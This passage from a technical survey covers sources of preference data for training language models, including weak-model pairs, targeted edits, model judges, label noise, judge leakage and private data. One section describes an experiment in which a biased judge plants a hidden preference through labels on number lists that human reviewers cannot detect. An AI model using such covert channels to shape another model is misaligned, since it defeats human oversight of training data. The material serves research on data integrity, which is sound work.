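Supervised fine-tuning reduced the number of headings the model wrote towards the number in the examples. DPO taught the model to add headings without any limit, and the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the one-heading difference within the other pairs must have caused the increase.

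DPO could exaggerate an unintended difference in the same way. A model told to answer badly may be curt, rude or absurd, whereas its ordinary mistakes are fluent and confident. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to detect these obvious flaws and still be unable to tell a sound answer from a plausible wrong one. A developer can check for this by testing the reward model on two sets of held-out pairs, one made with contrasting instructions and one made of ordinary responses that people have compared. High accuracy on the first set and near-chance accuracy on the second would mean that the reward model had mostly learned to detect which instruction produced a response.

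### A stronger model against a weaker one

The headings experiment tested what Geng and colleagues call the delta learning hypothesis. Let μ(x, y) be the quality of response y to prompt x, and consider preference pairs in which the chosen response y_c is better than the rejected response y_r, so that μ(x, y_c) > μ(x, y_r). The hypothesis is that in some natural pairs of this kind, y_c is no better than what the model can already write, so supervised fine-tuning on it would not help, but preference training on the pairs still improves the model beyond μ(x, y_c). The model learns from the difference between the responses, the delta.

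The simplest way to get such a difference is to take the chosen response from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model of the same family. One of the paper's pairs answers a word problem in which Dani brings 30 cupcakes to a class with 24 pupils and two adults present, and the question is how many are left after everyone gets one. The larger model counts 26 people and correctly answers 4, while the smaller one leaves out the adults and answers 6.

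In a second controlled experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to prefer its own answers over those of the 3-billion-parameter model, using 50,000 prompts. The chosen responses were therefore no better than what the model already wrote. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while supervised fine-tuning on the same answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the 1.1-point difference between the two DPO runs is better evidence because they used the same responses and differed only in the labels.

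The larger test replaced the preference data of Tülu 3, an open recipe for training language models. Tülu 3's developers had collected responses to 271,000 prompts, often using models with 70 billion parameters or more, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score the responses. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but generated both responses in each pair with small models and labeled the larger model's response as the chosen one. Generation took about 6% of the original computation when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses.

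| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data on these 11 benchmarks. Its 0.4-point lead means little because the researchers, like the Tülu developers, reported the best of five random seeds. About a third of the total improvement came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the length-corrected win rate rose from 12.2% to 36.1%.

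The averages also do not show on which benchmarks the chosen responses were strong. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger Qwen model scores 63.1 and the starting model only 31.2, so the starting model's rise to 42.6 after training is not evidence that it learned beyond the examples. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gives clearer evidence. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scores 75.7 there, slightly below the starting model's 76.0, yet training on the Llama model's responses raised the starting model's score to 81.5.

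Model size was a reasonable label for which response was better. It matched GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training with the size labels gave an average score of 63.4, compared with 62.9 when GPT-4o relabelled the pairs. Preference data from the same two Qwen models also raised the average of a second starting model, OLMo 2 7B, from 50.0 to 55.0. That model's own preference data raised it to 54.8.

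### How large a gap, and how good a chosen response

To separate the size of the gap from the quality of the chosen response, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for every pairing of the seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Performance after DPO improved as the average gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

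The chosen response needed to be roughly as good as what the starting model could write. Gains were smaller when it was worse, as with the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses, and grew little when it was better. Gains from supervised fine-tuning kept rising with response quality, but even fine-tuning on the 72-billion-parameter model's responses helped less than using the 3-billion-parameter model's responses in preference pairs. The starting model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on strong data, which may have limited what further supervised fine-tuning could add.

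Two datasets made the model worse. They paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with responses from the 32-billion and 14-billion models. The responses in each pair were close in quality, and both were much better than anything the starting model would write. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell. The researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were good.

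A larger model can also be worse than a smaller one on some qualities. The larger model in the best Qwen pair is easier to trick into harmful answers, averaging 57.6 against the smaller model's 71.1 on three tests of resistance to such tricks. Training on that pair lowered the starting model's score from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the label cannot explain the whole drop, but it probably favored the worse response on this quality. A developer can look for such cases by comparing the two generators on every quality that matters before making any pairs.

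### Why two weak teachers can help

The paper proves its hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier. Points x come from a normal distribution in d dimensions, and the correct label depends on which side of a hyperplane a point falls. A vector θ* perpendicular to that hyperplane defines the correct classifier. Any other classifier θ mislabels a share of points equal to its angle from θ* divided by 180°.

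Two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, label each point. Training raises the student's log-probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's label. If the teachers agree, the two changes cancel. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction

θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖.

Let α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the chosen and rejected teachers make with θ*. The component of this movement along θ* is proportional to α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, even if both are bad.

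The movement also has a sideways part, which comes from the teachers' errors. Any error that the teachers share cancels, which is an argument for taking both from one family, but the rest remains. Let α_0 be the cosine for the student before training, and let s measure how far the sideways movement overlaps with the student's own error. Training helps at first if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 s.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so s is usually close to zero. The paper calculates that in more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs would improve a student that is right 80% of the time, if the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time.

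The improvement can be tiny, though. If all the errors in this example are perpendicular and the student follows the average update, its accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. With further training, the sideways part dominates and accuracy falls towards 57%, below that of either teacher. The theory explains how weak teachers can help a stronger student, but it gives no reason to expect a gain of six points. It also makes stopping in time important, and it assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Real language models have learned from much the same text, so their errors may well overlap.

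### What else a fixed pair of models teaches

In October 2026, a second group, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, tested the hypothesis on more models and got much worse results (*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*). They started from OLMo2-1B-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, and the preference dataset its developers had built for it, which contains responses from many models ranked by a model judge. They kept the prompts, had a single pair of models rewrite all the responses, and labeled each pair by model size alone.

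| Preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT | Change in average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original data, many models and a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen3, 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2, 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2, 7B over 1B | −0.88 |

Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The original data improved all six, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. The smaller Qwen3 pair gave worse results on every model and left three of them worse than before.

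Curci and colleagues blame habits that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose that the larger model shows some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its responses, and the smaller model in a share p_r. If the two models write independently, someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when both responses have it or both lack it, can predict the label with accuracy

1/2 + 1/2 · |p_c − p_r|.

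More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. Averages over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. For example, in a dataset split evenly between mathematics and programming prompts, the larger model might use bullet points in 90% of mathematics answers and 30% of programming answers, while the smaller model does the reverse. Both models then use bullet points in 60% of their answers overall, but within each subject, bullet points still predict the label 80% of the time.

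The same formula applies to correctness, so the models' habits can outweigh it. Suppose the larger model is right 80% of the time and the smaller one 60%, and that they use bullet points in 90% and 30% of their responses, regardless of whether the answer is right. Correctness then predicts the label with 60% accuracy and bullet points with 80%. Pukdee and colleagues showed that when the two responses are sampled independently, the reward that best fits the labels is log[C(y)/R(y)], where C(y) and R(y) are now the probabilities that the larger and the smaller model write y. This is the log-odds that the larger model wrote the response, if both models were equally likely to have written it before seeing the text. In the example, being correct raises a response's reward by log(0.8/0.6) − log(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.98 points, and using bullet points raises it by log(0.9/0.3) − log(0.1/0.7) ≈ 3.04. A wrong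 answer with bullet points therefore scores about 2 points higher than a correct answer without them. The same holds for contrasting instructions, where the reward model learns to predict which instruction produced a response.

The most obvious pattern in the new data was length. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% in the original dataset. But it was longer in slightly less than half of the OLMo 2 pairs, and training on those pairs gave no better results.

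The researchers therefore looked at formatting. They reduced each answer to a set of school mathematics problems to 11 features, such as boxed results, numbered lists, bold text and the number of LaTeX symbols, and left length out. They then used a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses using these features alone, with no information about whether an answer was right. It scored 83% for one of the OLMo 2 pairs and 100% for another pair of models. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a chosen response picked at random above a rejected one picked at random, so guessing would score 50%.

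This check takes little compute, and a developer can run it before any training. A high score means that a shortcut is available, but doesn't prove that the language model used it. A low score rules out only the features on the list. Curci and colleagues have some indirect evidence that their models used a shortcut. During training, the share of pairs in which the chosen response had the higher implicit reward was about 27% higher with a single pair of generators than with the original data, but benchmark scores did not improve to match. Wider quality gaps or more consistent labels could also make pairs easier to tell apart, so the figure is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

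Their last experiment used more models to generate responses. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and drew the two responses to each prompt from different tiers. Models in the middle tier therefore generated both chosen and rejected responses, which makes the typical features of their responses less useful for predicting the label. In a smaller pool, which reused the models from the earlier pairs, the larger models always generated the chosen response.

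| Trained model | Average of single pairs | Smaller pool, labelled by size | Nine models in tiers | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine models helped in three cases out of four, mostly by raising scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about form. But IFEval was also one of the three benchmarks the researchers used to rank the generators, so some of the gain may come from labels that were more accurate for this skill. The smaller pool is a cleaner test of diversity, and it added only about a quarter of a point on average. Most of the gap with the original data remains, and differences in the judge, the generators or both could explain it.

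The two papers do not quite contradict each other, because the pair that matched the standard data for Geng and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, is not among the five that Curci and colleagues tried. Geng and colleagues used it again for OLMo 2 because it had been the best of three in the Tülu experiment. Its chosen responses were also slightly shorter on average than its rejected ones, so the model could not have learned from them simply to write more. It may just be an unusually good pair. A developer who picks two models by size alone will probably get results closer to those of the later paper, and can compare them with a run on judged data before relying on them. The developer can also use both kinds of data. According to Curci and colleagues, the developers of Olmo 3 found that judge labels and size labels complement each other.

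### Targeted edits

Two responses written separately differ in many ways, and only a few of these explain why one is better. A targeted edit starts from one response and changes only the parts that affect its quality. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, show GPT-4 both responses from an existing preference pair and ask it to improve the rejected one with as few changes as possible, using the chosen one as a guide. They then pair the original rejected response with its edited version, which becomes the new chosen response.

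Suppose the prompt asks for the largest of the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22, and the rejected response is "In descending order, the first number is 13." The preferred response changes only the 13 to 99. Each token's probability depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it, so the tokens before the edit have the same probability in both responses and cancel from the DPO margin. Almost all of the margin therefore comes from the number.

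The method needs to know which of the first two responses was better, but no judge compares the edited response with the original. For question answering and mathematics, the better response was the reference solution and the worse one was the model's own attempt. The editor could mark an attempt as already good enough, which removed 31% of the question-answering pairs and 43% of the mathematics pairs. For general instructions, the researchers used the labelled pairs in UltraFeedback. Editing all 61,135 pairs cost an estimated $876.

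Jiang and colleagues also changed the DPO loss to put more weight on the tokens that differ. They multiply the log-ratio of each such token by 1 + min(1/p, δ), where p is the probability the model currently gives the token and δ is a cap of around 2 to 3. All other tokens keep a weight of 1. A differing token with probability 0.5 therefore counts three times as much as a shared one if the cap is at least 2.

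The ablation below separates the effect of the edits from that of the weighting. The first two columns give accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the last two give AlpacaEval win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Training | Question answering | Mathematics | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 14.8 |
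| Token weights only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 15.2 |
| Edited pairs only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| Both | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 16.8 |

The edits helped more than the weights in three of the four columns. On AlpacaEval, the edited pairs alone slightly lowered the raw win rate, but the corrected rate rose from 16.0 to 20.6 because the model's answers became about a quarter shorter. Shorter answers of similar quality are an improvement for most readers, but a smaller one than that increase suggests.

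The direction of the edit also mattered. With the token weights in place, the corrected win rate was 22.4 when GPT-4 improved the rejected response and 18.9 when it made the chosen one worse, in each case using the other response as a guide. Without the guide, the rates fell to 19.8 and 17.6. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at imitating the subtle errors of a weak response because they have learned mainly to write well. If so, contrasting instructions have the same problem, since they depend on a model writing badly on request.

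Some edits were larger than intended. The researchers split the UltraFeedback pairs into six groups by edit distance, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of one text must change to turn it into the other. Editing lowered the average distance from 0.57 to 0.45 in the group with the most similar responses, and from 0.70 to 0.52 in the next group. Open-ended answers may have no single faulty word to replace, in which case the editor rewrites whole passages.

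This means the model could learn the editor's habits. GPT-4 edited every chosen response and none of the rejected ones, so its common phrases predict the label, just as a larger model's bullet points do. A classifier given only surface features of the changed passages would detect some of this. A stronger check is to have the editor reword the same passages without correcting anything. If the trained model's implicit reward rises for these reworded but still faulty responses, it has learned to prefer the editor's style. Developers also use deliberate edits to make reward models more robust, and they can instead keep the responses and change the prompt.

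## Labelling pairs with a model as judge

If a developer has two responses and no reason to expect one to be better, a model judge can choose between them. In a direct comparison, the judge's prompt contains instructions, the user's prompt and both responses, marked A and B, and ends at the point where the judge should write its verdict. The developer can record the verdict as a hard label, or compute a soft label from the probabilities the judge assigns to "A" and "B". If these are 0.6 and 0.3, dividing each by their sum gives a soft label of 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B.

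A reward model can train directly on soft labels. For a label q in favour of A and a margin m between the rewards of A and B, the loss is

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m),

which is lowest when σ(m) = q, or m = log[q / (1 − q)]. A label of 0.67 therefore sets a target margin of about 0.7, and a label of 0.5 sets a target of zero.

The judge can also score each response separately, as in the LLM-jp-4 recipe. The order of the responses then has no effect, but whole-number scores often tie. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) obtained finer scores by averaging the numbers from 1 to 10, each weighted by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to the scores 7, 8 and 9, the final score is 7.9.

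With either method, the instructions can simply ask for the better response, or include a written principle or a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that models now grade health advice against criteria written by experts. Written criteria let people inspect the intended standard, although the judge may not apply it correctly.

### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

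In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a harmless assistant at Anthropic using written principles instead of human labels for harmfulness. Their model generated two responses to each of 182,831 prompts. A separate feedback model then labelled each pair, using the conversation and one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

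Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Asking the judge to reason before answering improved its accuracy, but the judge then gave its choice a probability close to 1. Limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% led to better behaviour. The limit caps the target margin at log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, whereas a label of 0.99 would set it at 4.6.

Crowdworkers rated the final model as more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new model, because the evaluators were told to prefer answers that explained why the model objected, while the earlier labellers had often rewarded evasive refusals. When overtrained, the new model added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers.

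The general approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared it with human feedback. On summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the supervised starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. The figures for helpful dialogue were 63% and 64%. Evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

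### How well judges agree with people

In a 2023 study that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites, strong judges matched human preferences on general chat in over 80% of comparisons. But agreement figures depend heavily on whether they include ties. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, cites human agreement from the same study as 63% when a tie counts as a verdict and 81% when ties are excluded. *MindTailor*'s own three judges agreed with one another in 66–76% of cases with ties and 82–91% without them.

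A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on the test pairs. The best judge in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* matched 78.0% of the human labels for summaries, but Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested it only on pairs for which the human annotator had been highly confident. These pairs are probably easier, so the judge may not be better than a typical annotator, even though earlier researchers had put agreement between people at 73–77%.

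On subjective tasks, people may barely agree with each other. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people validate a judge's choices between arguments. Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, and the judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time. Matching a majority is easier than matching one person, but at that level of agreement an average person would match the majority of a large group at most about 67% of the time, so the judge did somewhat better than an individual.

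Judges also disagree more when two responses are close in quality. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), judges agreed with one another 78% of the time on average, and least often when comparing two Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A judge that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 judges on three benchmarks, and 11 of them moved four or more places between benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top three on all three.

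### Position bias

Many judges choose differently when the same two responses appear in the opposite order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In a test on long texts, GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset (*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, 2026).

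Stronger judges usually show less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* measured how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50% when each pair was judged in both orders. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure can miss some position bias, though. A judge that ignored the responses and picked the first position for half the pairs and the second for the rest would score zero.

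The direction of the bias can also change with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 329 pairs of summaries on which GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order. In 273 of them, the model picked whichever summary came second. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A correction fitted to one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

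The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge on both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping the verdict if the two runs agree and recording a tie otherwise. Lee, Phatale and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities from the two runs. If a response gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its soft label is 0.65 and the target margin is 0.62.

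A judge can have a good reason for its verdict even when the verdict changes with the order of the pair. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare a machine-learning study design with a copy containing a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in only one order, its explanation in that order identified the flaw 92.0% of the time, according to another model that knew the answer. Recording a tie would discard these correct verdicts. A developer could instead give both explanations to another judge.

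### What label errors do to the margin

Suppose response A is always better than B, but a share e of the labels is flipped at random. On average, this has the same effect as giving A a soft label of 1 − e in every pair, so the fitted margin is the log-odds of a correct label, log[(1 − e)/e].

| Labels flipped | Fitted margin | Log-ratio difference in DPO at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 22.0 |
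| 20% | 1.39 | 13.9 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 8.5 |

These margins assume that the model cannot distinguish flipped labels from correct ones, but a large model trained repeatedly on the same pairs could memorise the flipped labels.

If A wins with probability p, flipping a fraction e of the labels at random changes that probability to e + (1 − 2e)p. With 20% of labels flipped, a true margin of 1 shrinks to 0.57 and a true margin of 3 shrinks to 1.22. Large margins shrink proportionally more, but A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. The developer needs more data, however. For nearly even comparisons, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to measure a preference with the same precision, which is 1.6 times as many with 10% flipped and 6.25 times with 30%.

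Position bias acts like random error if the developer shuffles the order of the two responses. If position alone decides 30% of verdicts, half of those will be wrong by chance, so the error rate is 15% and the fitted margin is at most 1.73. If the larger model's response always comes first, position bias systematically favours or penalises that model.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones. Suppose the judge labels 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, but picks the longer response in the other 200, where the shorter one is better. The error rate is again 20%. A reward model that can distinguish these 200 pairs from the rest will learn the wrong preference for them, and more labels from the judge will reinforce the error. Its accuracy on new labels from the same judge could reach 100% even though it is wrong about a fifth of the pairs. If the errors were random, a reward model that is always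 right would score only 80% on such labels. A developer therefore needs some labels from another source to tell the two cases apart.

Human labellers and model judges can both make systematic errors. At Anthropic, for example, human labellers rewarded evasive answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it describes human mistakes as random noise that averages out and a judge's mistakes as a fixed bias. Still, a developer who uses a single judge for a whole dataset repeats that judge's bias throughout it.

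The results of Lee, Phatale and colleagues suggest that training can work even when the judge often disagrees with human labels. When they replaced the large judge with the smallest model in the same family, agreement with human labels on summaries fell from 78.0% to 62.7%. The trained model still beat the supervised starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large judge, and this difference was not statistically significant.

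### A preference hidden in the labels

A judge can pass a bias on even when nothing in the responses seems related to it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested this with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student, which had no special instructions, wrote five continuations of a list of numbers for each prompt. The judge had a system prompt telling it that it loved a certain animal, such as the cat.

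The researchers did not ask the judge for a written verdict, but scored each continuation by subtracting its log-probability under a neutral system prompt from its log-probability under the cat-loving one. The continuation with the highest score became the chosen response and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. They trained the student on these lists of numbers, then asked it in many different wordings to name its favourite of five animals.

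The experiment had two controls. In the neutral control, both of the judge's system prompts were neutral, and the researchers paired the most and least probable continuations. In the swapped control, they reversed the labels from the biased judge. Comparing normal with swapped training is the cleaner test because both runs use the same pairs, while the neutral control also selects for how predictable a list is.

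The table shows the difference between normal and swapped training in the student's preference for the target animal, apparently in percentage points.

| Target animal | Supervised fine-tuning, round 1 | Supervised fine-tuning, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

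Supervised fine-tuning used only the favoured continuation from each pair and produced small shifts. DPO produced much larger shifts for cats and lions, but it also trained on up to 30,000 pairs, while supervised fine-tuning used 10,000 examples. Normal DPO training raised the preference for cats by 5.47 points relative to the neutral control, and swapped training lowered it by 7.87. The effect on pandas was weak.

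In the second round, the trained students wrote new continuations, and the researchers repeated the judging and training. The effect grew for all three animals with supervised fine-tuning and shrank for all three with DPO. The paper's abstract mentions only the increase.

The result is limited by the use of the same model as student and judge, and by the choice of animals for which the judge already had a measurable preference. Picking a best and a worst from five continuations is also a choice among 20 options, so each pair can carry up to 4.3 bits, not the one bit the paper describes. Most importantly, the method needs the judge's internal probabilities. The planted preference did not transfer as intended when a judge with the same system prompt instead chose between two continuations by naming one. The normally trained student then showed the stronger preference for the target animal on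 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A judge previously trained to prefer the animal had more effect for lions and pandas, but still none for cats.

The experiment therefore shows that selection alone can transmit a preference under favourable conditions, but not that ordinary judges do this. If an ordinary judge did transmit a preference this way, people checking the pairs would see only numbers and have no reason to object.

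### Judges related to the student

A more common problem arises when a judge evaluates a student that learned from that judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the students.

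The leakage score measures by what percentage a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds the average of that rate and its win rate with another judge. If the student's win rate is 60% with its teacher and 40% with the other judge, the average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 20% higher. The score averages this excess over two students with different teachers. It was 23.6% for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, but close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama.

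Judges also favoured students taught by related models. With the same Mistral students, the score was 8.9% when the judges were other models in the teachers' series and 2.8% when they were from older series. The score stayed around 20% when an intermediate model had learned from the judge and then taught the student.

These students learned by copying their teachers' answers. When the teachers only labelled preference pairs for DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. Labelling therefore seems to leak less than writing responses, at least in this setup.

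The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. In another test, rewriting the responses to remove their style lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. Adjusting the judge's scores with held-out data cut a related measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3, but telling the judge to be fair did not help. A developer can avoid much of the problem by evaluating the result with a model unrelated to the one that made the training data.

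### Labels from private preferences

Some developers have human preferences that they can't share, because prompts and choices may reveal people's health or beliefs. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, use such data to build a judge and then label new pairs with it. Their method, DPPrefSyn, relies on differential privacy. A randomised procedure M satisfies this condition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible outputs,

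P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Apart from the small allowance δ, one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.65 at ε = 0.5, and at most about 55 at ε = 4.

The method converts each private response, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers called an embedding. It subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's, reduces the result to 20 dimensions, and sorts the private pairs into five clusters, which may reflect different tastes. It then fits a linear Bradley-Terry reward model to each cluster. Each step adds noise to protect privacy. An eighth of the privacy budget ε goes to reducing the dimensions, an eighth to clustering and the rest to the reward models.

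For each public prompt, a language model writes five responses. The method picks a cluster at random, with probability proportional to its size, and uses that cluster's reward model to find the best and worst responses. It discards pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.5. Developers can reuse the finished pairs without further privacy loss.

The table gives win rates, in percent, for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against the preferred responses in each test set, with GPT-4o as judge.

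| Private dataset | Real pairs, ε = 4 | Real pairs, no privacy | DPPrefSyn, ε = 0.5 | DPPrefSyn, ε = 4 | DPPrefSyn, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 6.12 | 8.20 | 9.86 | 11.85 | 12.36 |
| Anthropic-HH | 36.74 | 38.72 | 55.08 | 56.51 | 57.53 |
| TL;DR | 63.00 | 64.52 | 67.50 | 68.56 | 72.20 |

DPPrefSyn loses 2.5 to 4.7 points when going from no privacy to ε = 0.5. It still beats the real pairs, largely because its generator writes better responses than those in the private datasets. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, private training on newly generated responses raised the win rate from 6.12% to 9.52%, more than half the way to DPPrefSyn's 11.85%. The generator can matter more than the privacy setting. With Llama 3 8B as the generator, DPPrefSyn did worse than private training on real pairs for two of three newer models. An additional baseline, in which an ordinary public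 judge labels the same generated responses, would show how much the private preferences contribute.

The privacy guarantee covers one example, so a person who contributed many pairs has weaker protection. The proof accounts for the dimension reduction, the clustering and the reward models, but not for the cluster sizes, which the method also takes from the private data. Adding a little noise to those counts should fix this with little harm to the results. Attempts to detect whether a given pair was in the private data did little better than chance even without privacy noise, so they do not show that the noise was necessary.

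### Choosing judges, votes and human checks

A developer should choose a judge by testing it on human-labelled pairs from the intended task. About 400 pairs are enough to measure 80% agreement to within 4 points. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which counts a judge as correct only if it picks the better response in both orders of presentation. A judge that always picks the first response scores zero on this measure, even though it scores 50% on ordinary accuracy when the pairs are shuffled.

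The first extra call to the judge should show it the same pair in reversed order. Votes from other judges help if their errors are independent. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time have a correct majority 89.6% of the time, which raises the fitted margin from 1.39 to 2.15. Real judges, however, share many errors. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges was less accurate than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences. Repeated votes from one judge are even less dependable. Averaging over five sampled lines of reasoning helped slightly in *Constitutional AI*, but in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, averaging over several samples lowered agreement with people.

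Developers can give a tie a soft label of 0.5 when training a reward model, so that the model learns to score the two responses about equally. Standard DPO needs a winner, so developers usually drop ties, but dropping too many close pairs can lower performance. On OpenAssistant, DPPrefSyn scored 11.26% with no minimum gap, 11.85% with a minimum of 0.5 and 9.16% with a minimum of 1. The difference between the first two scores is within the variation between runs.

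Pairs on which the judge changes its verdict, or on which unrelated judges disagree, are good candidates for human review. But a judge can also make systematic errors confidently and consistently, so people should label a random sample of the pairs that seem settled, without seeing the judge's choice. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that AI labels agreed well with human labels on some categories of prompt and poorly on others, so the sample should cover every category. If the judge does badly in one, the developer can have people label all the pairs in that category. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones in training, so a small budget for human labels may be better spent on finding such categories than on enlarging the dataset.

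## Comparing the same responses under different prompts

A model can often predict which response is preferred without reading the prompt, because the judge prefers long answers or because one generator often uses bullet points. A developer can prevent this by keeping the same two responses and changing the prompt so that the preference reverses.

Suppose prompt x₁ is "Explain in three sentences why the sky is blue," and prompt x₂ asks for one sentence instead. Response y₁ is "Sunlight contains every colour. Air scatters blue light more strongly than red. Blue light therefore reaches us from all parts of the sky." Response y₂ is "The sky is blue because air scatters blue light more strongly than red." y₁ is better under x₁ and y₂ is better under x₂, because each has the number of sentences the prompt asks for.

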